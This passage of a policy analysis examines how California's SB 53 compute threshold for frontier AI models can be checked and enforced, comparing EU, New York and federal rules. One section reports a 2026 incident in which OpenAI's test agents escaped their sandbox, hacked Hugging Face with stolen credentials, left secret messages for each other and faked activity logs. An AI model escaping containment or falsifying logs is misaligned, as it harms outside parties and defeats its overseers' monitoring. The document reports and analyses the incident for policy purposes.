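SB 53 sets no penalty for misclassification itself. The Attorney General would have to sue over the documents missing as a result, and would have to prove both the model's compute and the developer's revenue. If a court counted each missing document once, a large developer that had released one misclassified model and had no safety framework would owe at most $2 million, compared with the $180 million cost of Model C's first training run.

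The whistleblower provisions protect only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. They probably would not protect an engineer who counts training tokens or an accountant who pays the cloud bill, even at a company far above the threshold.

The premises largely hold, but a wrong claim has no legal effect. A company above the threshold breaks the law if it releases the model without a transparency report, even if it believes it is below the threshold. The Attorney General has to prove the compute total before any of these provisions apply, but the act provides no way to obtain that figure.

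### Powers that do not depend on the threshold

SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under other laws, and several of those laws apply to companies of any size.

California's Government Code lets the Attorney General investigate suspected violations of state law and subpoena documents before filing a lawsuit. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court held that the heads of state departments can use this power without first bringing charges. It compared them to a grand jury, which can investigate just to satisfy itself that nobody is breaking the law. The Attorney General could therefore demand model C's training configuration, scheduler logs and classification memo without first showing that model C is a frontier model, and could also subpoena the cloud provider. If a company objects that a demand is too broad or irrelevant, the state has to ask a court to enforce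 it.

Subpoenas largely solve the problem of proof, but the Attorney General first needs a reason to suspect a particular company. Without a filing, that suspicion has to come from an outside estimate, an employee or an incident. Outside estimates can single out a model as large as Grok 3, but not one as close to the threshold as model C.

An employee is a more promising source, and general employment law gives more protection here than SB 53 does. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose to the authorities reveals a violation of law. SB 53 expressly preserves this protection, including for employees outside its own narrow definition. An engineer who knew about the teacher's text might reasonably conclude that model C's total was 1.12 × 10^26 and that the company should have published a transparency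 report. The engineer should keep the protection even if a court later excluded the teacher's text and calculated a total of 9.2 × 10^25.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A false compute figure could be a fraudulent practice if it was likely to deceive customers, and the state would not have to connect it to catastrophic risk. Because the law covers unlawful practices, the state can also treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. SB 53 sets no fine for a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million, but the Attorney General could sue such a company under the Unfair Competition Law for failing to publish a transparency report and seek up to $2,500 per violation. He would still have to prove that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

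Private groups can use this law too. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They rely on incidents in which AI models acted without human control. But private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property, and only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties.

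The circularity argument is also weaker against a company that already acknowledges having a frontier model. SB 53's rules on false statements and whistleblowers apply to that company, and it must have a safety framework if its revenue is above $500 million. The Attorney General can ask why the framework leaves out a second model, and SB 53 protects an employee responsible for critical-incident risk who reports the omission. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework, so it would take a legal risk by claiming to apply the framework to all its frontier models while knowingly leaving one out.

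That leaves companies approaching the threshold for the first time. Model C's developer is one of them if it bought the teacher's text from another company and has no larger model of its own.

### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

From 2027, New York's new office can check its list of companies that have filed disclosure statements against the companies known to sell advanced models, and write to any that are missing. In California, an official would have to notice that a company had not published certain documents on its website.

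A company that wrongly considers itself exempt will still not file, but the office can also make rules. If the office specified how to count rollouts and synthetic data, a developer could no longer defend a low total by choosing the most favourable interpretation. It is less certain that the office could require companies claiming exemption to file anything.

In Illinois, an independent auditor might discover that a large frontier developer had misclassified a model, if the auditor saw it as part of the job to ask how the developer decided which models its framework covers. This would not help with a company that considers itself exempt and so hires no auditor.

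An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis.

### Why the Hugging Face attack went unreported

The first public test of SB 53's reporting rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using AI agents, which are programs that let a model carry out a series of actions by itself. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had confined the agents to a sandbox, a test environment isolated from the internet. The agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that fetched software from outside.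 They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test and broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The company found that the agents accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so SB 53's 15-day deadline for any report would have passed by 5 August. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

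Snow could have meant the compute threshold, the amount of harm or some other part of the definition by "threshold". SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the known facts can be compared with each.

| Kind of incident | Facts of the Hugging Face attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, causing death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury | No |
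| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed types of conduct, but the reported harm is nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported death or injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents reportedly faked parts of their activity logs | Arguable |

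The amount of harm alone rules out the first three. The fourth requires no injury or damage, but it applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion appears only in the definition's clause on deception, and it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

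According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs for monitoring, faking them comes close to what the clause describes. Anyone arguing that OpenAI should have reported the attack would still have to show that it demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that agents looking for the answers to a test, and taking five datasets, were far from causing mass deaths.

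METR published its findings in late August, after the hearing, so Snow's answer may have been right given what he knew but less certain two weeks later. The public would not necessarily know if OpenAI had then filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

All four kinds of incident require a frontier model, so the state could have ended the inquiry earlier if it had found that the models fell below the compute threshold. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. An unreleased model can be a frontier model because the definition depends on training. Neither Snow's remark nor his office's later statement, as Mission Local reports them, mentions compute. The office said in the statement that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company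 reportable". Nothing in these accounts shows that the state checked either model's training compute, and it would not have needed to if it had already decided that the harm was too small.

The state's response also suggests that the definition of an incident was the obstacle. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations on updating that definition to include losses of control "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) likewise says that SB 53 sets a high bar because it requires deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The recommendations Newsom released in November include wider incident reporting, CalMatters reports. OpenAI had asked California in August to strengthen the law, which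 it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so his view assumes that at least one of OpenAI's models was above it. Mission Local reports no figures from him to support that assumption.

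### Whether anyone was complying

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Companies have to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, so outsiders can easily see whether they have done so. Outsiders can't see incident reports or the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to the state. The state's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, but SB 53 requires it to be anonymised and aggregated, so it won't show whether a particular company has filed. Published documents also don't show whether a company has left out a model it should have covered.

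Bauer-Kahan also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. The remark makes more sense if she meant the compute threshold, since she was describing companies rather than incidents. If so, it conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released seven months before Newsom signed the bill. It would also mean that Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, believed it initially covered no finished model and still couldn't tell almost a year later whether that had changed.

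### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the subpoena to October. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

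Bonta did not bring a separate claim under SB 53. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, and IBTimes UK describes the same two claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and that its unsafe testing endangered the public. He could still rely on a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and the title page would not show whether he does.

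Bonta is requesting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law of up to $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI entities, the maximum would be $400,000. By comparison, SB 53 allows up to $1 million for failing to report a single critical safety incident. The total under the Unfair Competition Law would be far larger if the court instead counted violations by, for instance, the number of customers misled. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to test more safely.

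Bonta may have relied on older laws because they require less proof. To win under SB 53's rule on false statements, he would have to show that OpenAI was a frontier developer and that its statements concerned catastrophic risk from its frontier models. He does not need a compute total to argue that OpenAI deceived its customers or created a public nuisance. The court could therefore decide the whole case without ruling on how to count training compute.

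The complaint's introduction, Reuters' reports and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) don't mention a request for compute records. They describe a dispute about incidents, safeguards and monitoring. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents relevant to the claims, so Bonta might obtain OpenAI's training records if SB 53's coverage became an issue. But OpenAI could reasonably object that the number of operations used to train its agents is irrelevant to a case about a test environment that failed to contain them.

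The investigation also shows that a company can, at least at first, withhold much of what a subpoena demands. Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of responding with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. By the time he sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control, about a third of the number it gave his office, but it allegedly refused to provide detailed information about all of them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the lawsuit singled it out over something every major AI laboratory had found. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

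A similar response would help little in a dispute over compute. If model C's developer answered a subpoena with only a total of 9.2 × 10^25 operations, the state could not tell that the figure left out the compute used to generate the teacher's text. The state would need the training configuration, the token counts and the source of the synthetic data, the records a company has most reason to protect as trade secrets. It might have to go to court to get them.

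The outside investigators OpenAI invited could not have filled this gap. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to an 18-day period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Their task was to explain the agents' behaviour, which doesn't require a count of the operations used in training.

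### Anthropic's statement about its Claude models

According to a news aggregator, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The statement as reported does not include a total for any model or a method of counting.

Developers rarely claim non-coverage in public, but this statement makes the claim about models, not about the company. "Most" allows for some models above the threshold, and one would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. If a company released nine models in a year, the statement would be true with five below the threshold and four above it. SB 53 would require neither transparency reports nor incident reports for the five below it.

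The claim is plausible, since Epoch AI's likely range for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, already extended below the threshold. But its truth may depend on whether McCandlish meant cumulative compute or only each model's latest training run. If Anthropic built one Claude model on another's weights, or trained it on text that a larger model wrote, the two counts could put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

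Readers might not be able to tell from Anthropic's publications which models it considers covered. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests. A developer may publish system cards for all its models even if the law requires transparency reports for only some of them.

A public statement gives the state something to investigate. The Attorney General could ask Anthropic for the list of models and the calculation for each, using the same general powers he used against OpenAI. He would not first have to show that any model was above 10^26.

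## Rules that would make a claim of non-coverage easier to check

California's Attorney General must find a reason to suspect a claim of non-coverage before contesting it, and must then prove the compute total. The European Union's AI Act requires the developer to do more of that work. The table shows how the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* and the Act's later articles on enforcement applies to a model.

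| Step | What happens | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|
| **Notification** (Article 52) | The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will | The provider supplies the information that demonstrates this |
| **Rebuttal** (Article 52) | With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk | The provider must substantiate the argument, or the Commission rejects it |
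| **Alert** (Article 90) | A panel of independent scientific experts warns the Commission about a model | The panel gives its reasons |
| **Designation** (Article 52) | The Commission classifies a model itself, with or without an alert | The Commission applies criteria listed in an annex |
| **Reassessment** (Article 52) | The provider asks the Commission to lift a designation, after six months at the earliest | The provider brings new and detailed reasons |
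| **Information request** (Article 91) | The Commission demands documents or answers | The Commission states its purpose, and the provider must answer accurately |
| **Evaluation** (Article 92) | The Commission tests the model or appoints experts to do so | The Commission must have found the documents insufficient, or be investigating a systemic risk |
| **Fine** (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission must show intent or negligence |

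The two-week notification period can begin before training does. Model C passes 10^25 on the twelfth day of its 83-day run, but the developer would have known from the run plan that it would do so. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify when they commit resources to a run, and ask for more clarity about how certain a provider must be by then that the run will cross the threshold.

The right of rebuttal concerns the model's risks, so it does not help a provider that disputes the compute calculation. A provider that thinks it used fewer than 10^25 operations doesn't notify, as in California. The EU differs from California in what the Commission can do next.

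The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk without proving that its training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission can also consider the model's size, benchmark results and number of users, and it can infer compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training. Outsiders can sometimes estimate those figures.

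Second, the Commission can ask the provider. Annex XI of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the computation used in training, whether or not the model is near 10^25 FLOP. For example, the model with a tenth of model C's compute at every stage totals 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP without its teacher's text and 1.12 × 10^25 with it. Its provider should already have a written figure, and the Commission can demand that figure and the method behind it. The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer even if the model turns out to be below the threshold. For a company with $5 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $150 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

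The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the documentation duty unless the model has systemic risk. A provider that releases its weights under an open licence and wrongly estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have no documentation to hand over, though the Commission could still send it questions.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections. Because this list will identify models, unlike the lists of companies in New York and Illinois, an outsider will be able to see whether a provider has acknowledged one model but left out another.

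The Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines only since August 2026, so it is still unclear how hard it will press providers about their calculations.

### California's review of its definitions

SB 53 gives no agency comparable powers, but its yearly review of the definitions could make coverage easier to check. The California Department of Technology carries out the review and must aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

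Few provisions in the state laws address the problem as directly as this provision, but it is only a factor in a recommendation, and it competes with the aims of simplicity and early determination. A threshold based on yearly spending would be easier to verify than one based on operations, but a company can't know in January what it will have spent by December. Outsiders could test the finished model's abilities, but the test would come too late for early determination.

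The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. It also told commenters not to include confidential information, and it plans to share the comments publicly. That is fair to other participants, but it left developers no way to use the process to show the state how their own totals change under different counting rules.

The first recommendations will reach a Legislature that already has two other documents to consider, both published in November 2026.

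One comes from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, list which companies should be subject to the law among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risk and disclose evidence, while government bodies verify what the companies claim. That verification starts only once a company accepts that it is covered, so the choice of scope comes before everything else in their scheme. (One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.)

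The other is the state Government Operations Agency's report, which followed Newsom's executive order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". If the standards did apply to every company, a developer would gain less by claiming to be below a threshold. But someone would still have to define "powerful" and "large", because the same announcement describes independent oversight of "powerful" models, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports a proposed duty for developers of "large" systems to show that they can shut them down.

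Three of the agency's other recommendations, as listed by Jefferson Public Radio, bear on compute claims. First, developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This differs from training compute, since most experiments never feed into a released model, but both count toward the company's total compute, so a reviewer could check whether the two figures are consistent. Second, the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies itself. A METR staff member told a Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Third, whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, some of whom will know which weights a run started from. To help expose a wrong claim of non-coverage, it would also have to protect people at companies that deny being frontier developers.

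### Putting the claim in writing

The cheapest reforms leave the threshold where it is and make the developer write down its reasoning.

A state could require developers to sign a declaration giving the model's total training compute, the formula and inputs used to calculate it, the weights that training started from, and anything left out of the total. Model C's declaration might give a total of 9.2 × 10^25 operations and state that this excludes the generation of 10 trillion tokens by another company's model. An official could see the entire dispute from that statement. A knowingly false declaration would be an offence whether or not the model's true total exceeded the threshold.

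The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early version of SB 1047, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance with the bill's duties under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers could use the same form for a statement that the duties don't apply.

The best objection is that an officer can sign a false declaration honestly. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an officer who sincerely believes that the teacher's text doesn't count has not committed perjury. The declaration would still disclose the exclusion, which is its main purpose.

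A law also needs to specify who must sign a declaration. Hobbyists and university groups train models constantly, and requiring a declaration for each one would be excessive. One answer is a reporting band, which would require developers somewhat below the threshold to notify the state but give them no other duties. Since honest estimates of the same training run can differ by a factor of two, a sensible band would extend from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations. At $3.60 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a model at the bottom of the band costs $125 million in computing, so the expense of filing a few pages of arithmetic would be negligible.

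A developer could claim to be just under the band's lower edge, but to hide a frontier model this way, it would have to report less than half of the true total. For a model like model C, omitting recomputation, attention or the teacher's text isn't enough to do that, though omitting an entire earlier run might be. Model C2's developer announced 5 × 10^25 operations when the cumulative total was 1.22 × 10^26, and a slightly shorter second run would have put the announced figure below the band. A notice therefore has to cover starting weights as well as operations.

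A band would also reduce the abrupt change in duties that Brookings calls a regulatory cliff and that some critics see in SB 53's thresholds. At present, a developer that goes from 9.9 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26 operations moves from no duties to all those of a frontier developer. Lawmakers may still resist a band. According to the California State Assembly committee's analysis, they responded to opposition by narrowing SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold.

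A requirement to keep a record is even less demanding for a company. US air-pollution law has had one for decades. Under 40 CFR 63.10(b)(3), a federal regulation on hazardous air pollutants, the owner of a plant in a regulated industry that emits these pollutants may conclude that a standard doesn't apply, for instance because an enforceable limit keeps the plant's emissions low enough. The owner must then keep a signed record of that determination, including an analysis detailed enough for the Environmental Protection Agency to reach its own finding.

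Applied to AI, the rule would require any developer with a foundation model above, say, 10^25 operations to keep a dated, signed explanation of why the model isn't a frontier model. The developer would file nothing and would reveal trade secrets only if the state asked. The date would stop a company from choosing the most favourable method after a subpoena arrives. A company could still choose that method beforehand, but it would have to use the same method for its next model or explain the change.

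The weakness of a retained record is that nobody reads it until they have a reason to. Pollution inspectors can visit a plant in a regulated industry, see the chimney and ask for the file, but SB 53 has no inspectors. The record would make an investigation faster and its result more reliable, but something else would have to prompt the investigation. A retention rule would therefore be useful alongside a reporting band but a weak substitute for one.

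### Settling the question in advance

A published counting standard would settle whether a developer's counting method is right, at least in disputes where nobody contests the facts. Writing down the method doesn't settle that. For example, both sides could agree on how much text model C's teacher generated but disagree about whether it counts, and one sentence in a regulation would resolve the disagreement.

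The EU's guidelines show that a regulator can produce such a standard. New York's new office has the power to make rules, while in California the Legislature would have to grant that power. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have gone much further by letting the Government Operations Agency set the compute threshold itself. The existing definition would have stayed in force if the agency had not acted by 2027.

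A standard is hard to maintain because training methods change. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before developers began releasing reasoning models. A detailed list of what counts also shows developers which uncounted activities they could expand. Erben and colleagues favour counting all compute that contributes to a model's abilities unless the standard excludes it. The Legislature could limit both problems by making this the general rule and asking an agency to update the exclusions every year.

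Advance rulings would deal with cases that a general standard misses. US taxpayers can ask the Internal Revenue Service how the law applies to a planned transaction. The answer, called a private letter ruling, protects them if they described the facts fully and accurately. A developer planning to merge three specialist models could likewise ask a state office whether to add their totals. If the office published its rulings without names or trade secrets, other companies could see its reasoning.

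Rulings would have to be fast, because one that took six months would arrive after an 83-day run had finished, and a company racing its competitors won't wait. The office would need engineers who could earn far more at the companies they advise. It would also hear mostly from cautious developers, not the ones a regulator most needs to find. Still, a developer that knew of the procedure and chose not to use it would have trouble arguing later that the law was too vague to follow.

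### Counting money instead of operations

Another approach, recommended in a Carnegie Endowment essay (2025), is to base regulation of frontier AI primarily on characteristics of the company, such as its total yearly spending on AI research or on compute, and only secondarily on those of the model, such as the number of operations used to train it.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and instead covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Model C's developer spent $280 million on chips for its first run and reinforcement learning, or $380 million in total if it also bought the teacher's text for $100 million. The bill would cover it in either case, whatever its utilisation and whether or not discarded rollouts count, and an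 official could establish this from a few invoices.

A spending test makes it possible to check almost everything that a compute test leaves in dispute, but it introduces disputes about accounting. A company that buys chips for $1.2 billion and spreads the cost over five years records $240 million a year, while a company using chips it has already written off may record very little. The vetoed SB 1047 dealt with this by valuing compute at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, whatever the developer had paid. But it used the cost "as reasonably assessed" by the developer, so a test based on cost can rely on the developer's own judgment just as much as one based on operations.

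The more serious objection is that money is a poor measure of danger. A company could spend $100 million a year on many harmless models, and a capable team could distil a powerful one for $4 million. A spending test also counts only money already spent. The newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* criticises the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in 2026, for a similar flaw. The bill tests the revenue a model has already earned, so every new product starts out uncovered, although its first day may be the most dangerous.

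Some proposals combine several tests. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending or in AI revenue, more than 10^26 operations, and more than 500 employees working on AI. Outsiders can check several of these from public documents. A developer could hide its training compute but would struggle to hide 500 employees and a $10 billion valuation. The drawback is complexity, which the California Department of Technology's review is supposed to reduce.

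### Testing the model itself

Capability tests are the only approach that needs no records from the developer. Anyone with access to a released model can run the tests and publish the scores.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, as the European Commission applies it, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can already assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. California's expert report of June 2025 proposed thresholds that consider test performance, the number of commercial users and the level of risk alongside computation, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

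Fixed capability tests quickly become outdated. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball, notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after its release, although GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. A law that covered every model as capable as GPT-4 would soon have covered models that run on a laptop. If the threshold instead rose as the best models improved, whether a developer was covered would depend on what its competitors released.

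Developers can also influence test results. A model may score lower because its developer trained it to refuse certain questions, or higher because it has more time to work on each answer. Outsiders also can't test models that a company uses only internally, and these are likely to include the most advanced ones.

Capability scores are better used as a reason to investigate a developer than as the definition of a frontier model. If a model scored unusually well for the training compute its developer claimed, a regulator that could ask for the developer's compute declaration would soon know whether the figure was wrong. Erben and colleagues defend compute as the main trigger for coverage on similar grounds. They acknowledge that its link with capability has weakened, but say that it remains the best measure available before a model is deployed.

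### The dispute over 10^25

The simplest change to the state definitions would be to replace 10^26 with 10^25, the European figure. In October 2026, a draft federal bill with that threshold was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI in 2025, attributed it to Anthropic.

*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks allowed that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies. He objected that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" a year earlier, meaning that it sought rules that would hurt its competitors.

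In July 2025, Anthropic published a proposal for a transparency law that would exempt start-ups, with suggested cut-offs such as $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or capital. McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations also counts against the charge of self-interest, since a lower threshold would probably cover more of them. A lower threshold could still favour Anthropic, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small rival.

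Ease of verification is a strong reason to set the threshold at 10^25 operations. Model C, at 9.2 × 10^25, is 8% below the state threshold, and its status depends on whether the developer counts the operations used for recomputation, discarded rollouts, monthly updates and the teacher's text. With a threshold of 10^25, those choices would not affect its status, because the model would have more than nine times the threshold amount. The developer would have to leave out almost nine tenths of the operations to claim an exemption.

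Outside estimates would become useful too. Epoch AI's most confident estimates allow for a factor-of-three error, so a central estimate above 3 × 10^25 would be enough to show coverage. Claude Opus 4's estimated range, 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, straddles the state threshold but is entirely above the European one. The same is true of both estimates for GPT-4.5.

If the threshold were lowered to 10^25 operations, other models would be close to it. The developer of a model with a tenth of model C's compute would have the same argument that model C's developer has now. There would probably be more such cases, because 10^25 operations cost about $25 million at the prices used here, compared with $250 million for 10^26, and more companies can afford the smaller sum. But an error would matter less, because a model wrongly exempted at 1.1 × 10^25 operations would be well behind the frontier.

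Sacks's word "eventually" points to a difficulty that Ball described in 2024. A fixed threshold covers more companies each year because computing gets cheaper. If the price of an operation halved every two years, 10^25 operations would cost about $6 million after four years and $1.6 million after eight. But raising the threshold to keep up would leave some capable models uncovered, because better algorithms let developers build the same abilities with fewer operations. Ball concludes that compute thresholds suit a period of a couple of years and a handful of companies. Ball also notes that later versions of SB 1047, which added a $100 million cost test, would in effect have raised the compute threshold as prices fell.

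The claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend, because most start-ups build products on other companies' models and train nothing near this size. It could come true if the law counted the original developer's compute towards a modified model and treated the modifier as the developer. A start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would then have a model at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That would exceed the lower threshold but not one of 10^26, so a bill with the lower threshold needs a clear rule for modifiers, such as the Commission's one-third test, more than the present state laws do.

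Lawmakers could also add a second test, based on revenue or spending, to keep small companies out, and apply the heavier duties only to companies above it. Erben and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and adjusting it regularly. That would answer much of Sacks's objection, but each adjustment would change which models the threshold covers.

### The FRONTIER Act

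A bill in Congress already combines compute with spending. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes the bill's three levels.

| Level | Trigger | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; no minimum revenue | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
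| **Large** | Also $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also a published safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
| **Very large** | Also $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The spending test ignores accounting treatment, so a company that bought $1.2 billion of chips could not stay under $1 billion by spreading the cost over five years. The test also reaches some companies that SB 53 regulates lightly. The laboratory with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales, for example, is not a large frontier developer under that law. Under the federal bill, it would be large once it had spent $1 billion, if it also had $50 million in revenue. Its $200 million of interest income would be enough if interest counts as revenue. Otherwise, the laboratory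 would remain at the lowest level. The commentary's objection to an earlier draft, which relied on revenue alone, was that a well-funded laboratory with no sales could train frontier models without any duties.

For model C, the bill would change very little. Its developer spent $380 million, so unless it spent another $620 million on AI over the same three years, it could only be covered as an ordinary frontier developer. That depends on whether the model took more than 10^26 operations, which the developer would again be the first to decide. Registration starts at the second level, so if the developer wrongly considered itself exempt, its absence from the registry would not reveal the mistake. The institute wants Congress to extend the registry to the lowest level.

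It also wants Congress to reverse the bill's rule that the government may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Raising the threshold would address Sacks's concern about start-ups, but it would also reopen disputes over whether the law applies to models that had been clearly covered.

The bill would let the Department of Commerce suspend a dangerous model and would set penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, but the commentary found no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents. The department could therefore order a company to switch off a model without being able to make it produce the training configuration. The bill would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including, according to its sponsors, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It makes exceptions for general law, so California's Attorney General might keep his subpoena power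 and still be able to use the Unfair Competition Law. But New York's office could lose the duties that its counting rules were meant to support. The federal bill also has no equivalent of the European power to demand a developer's calculation.
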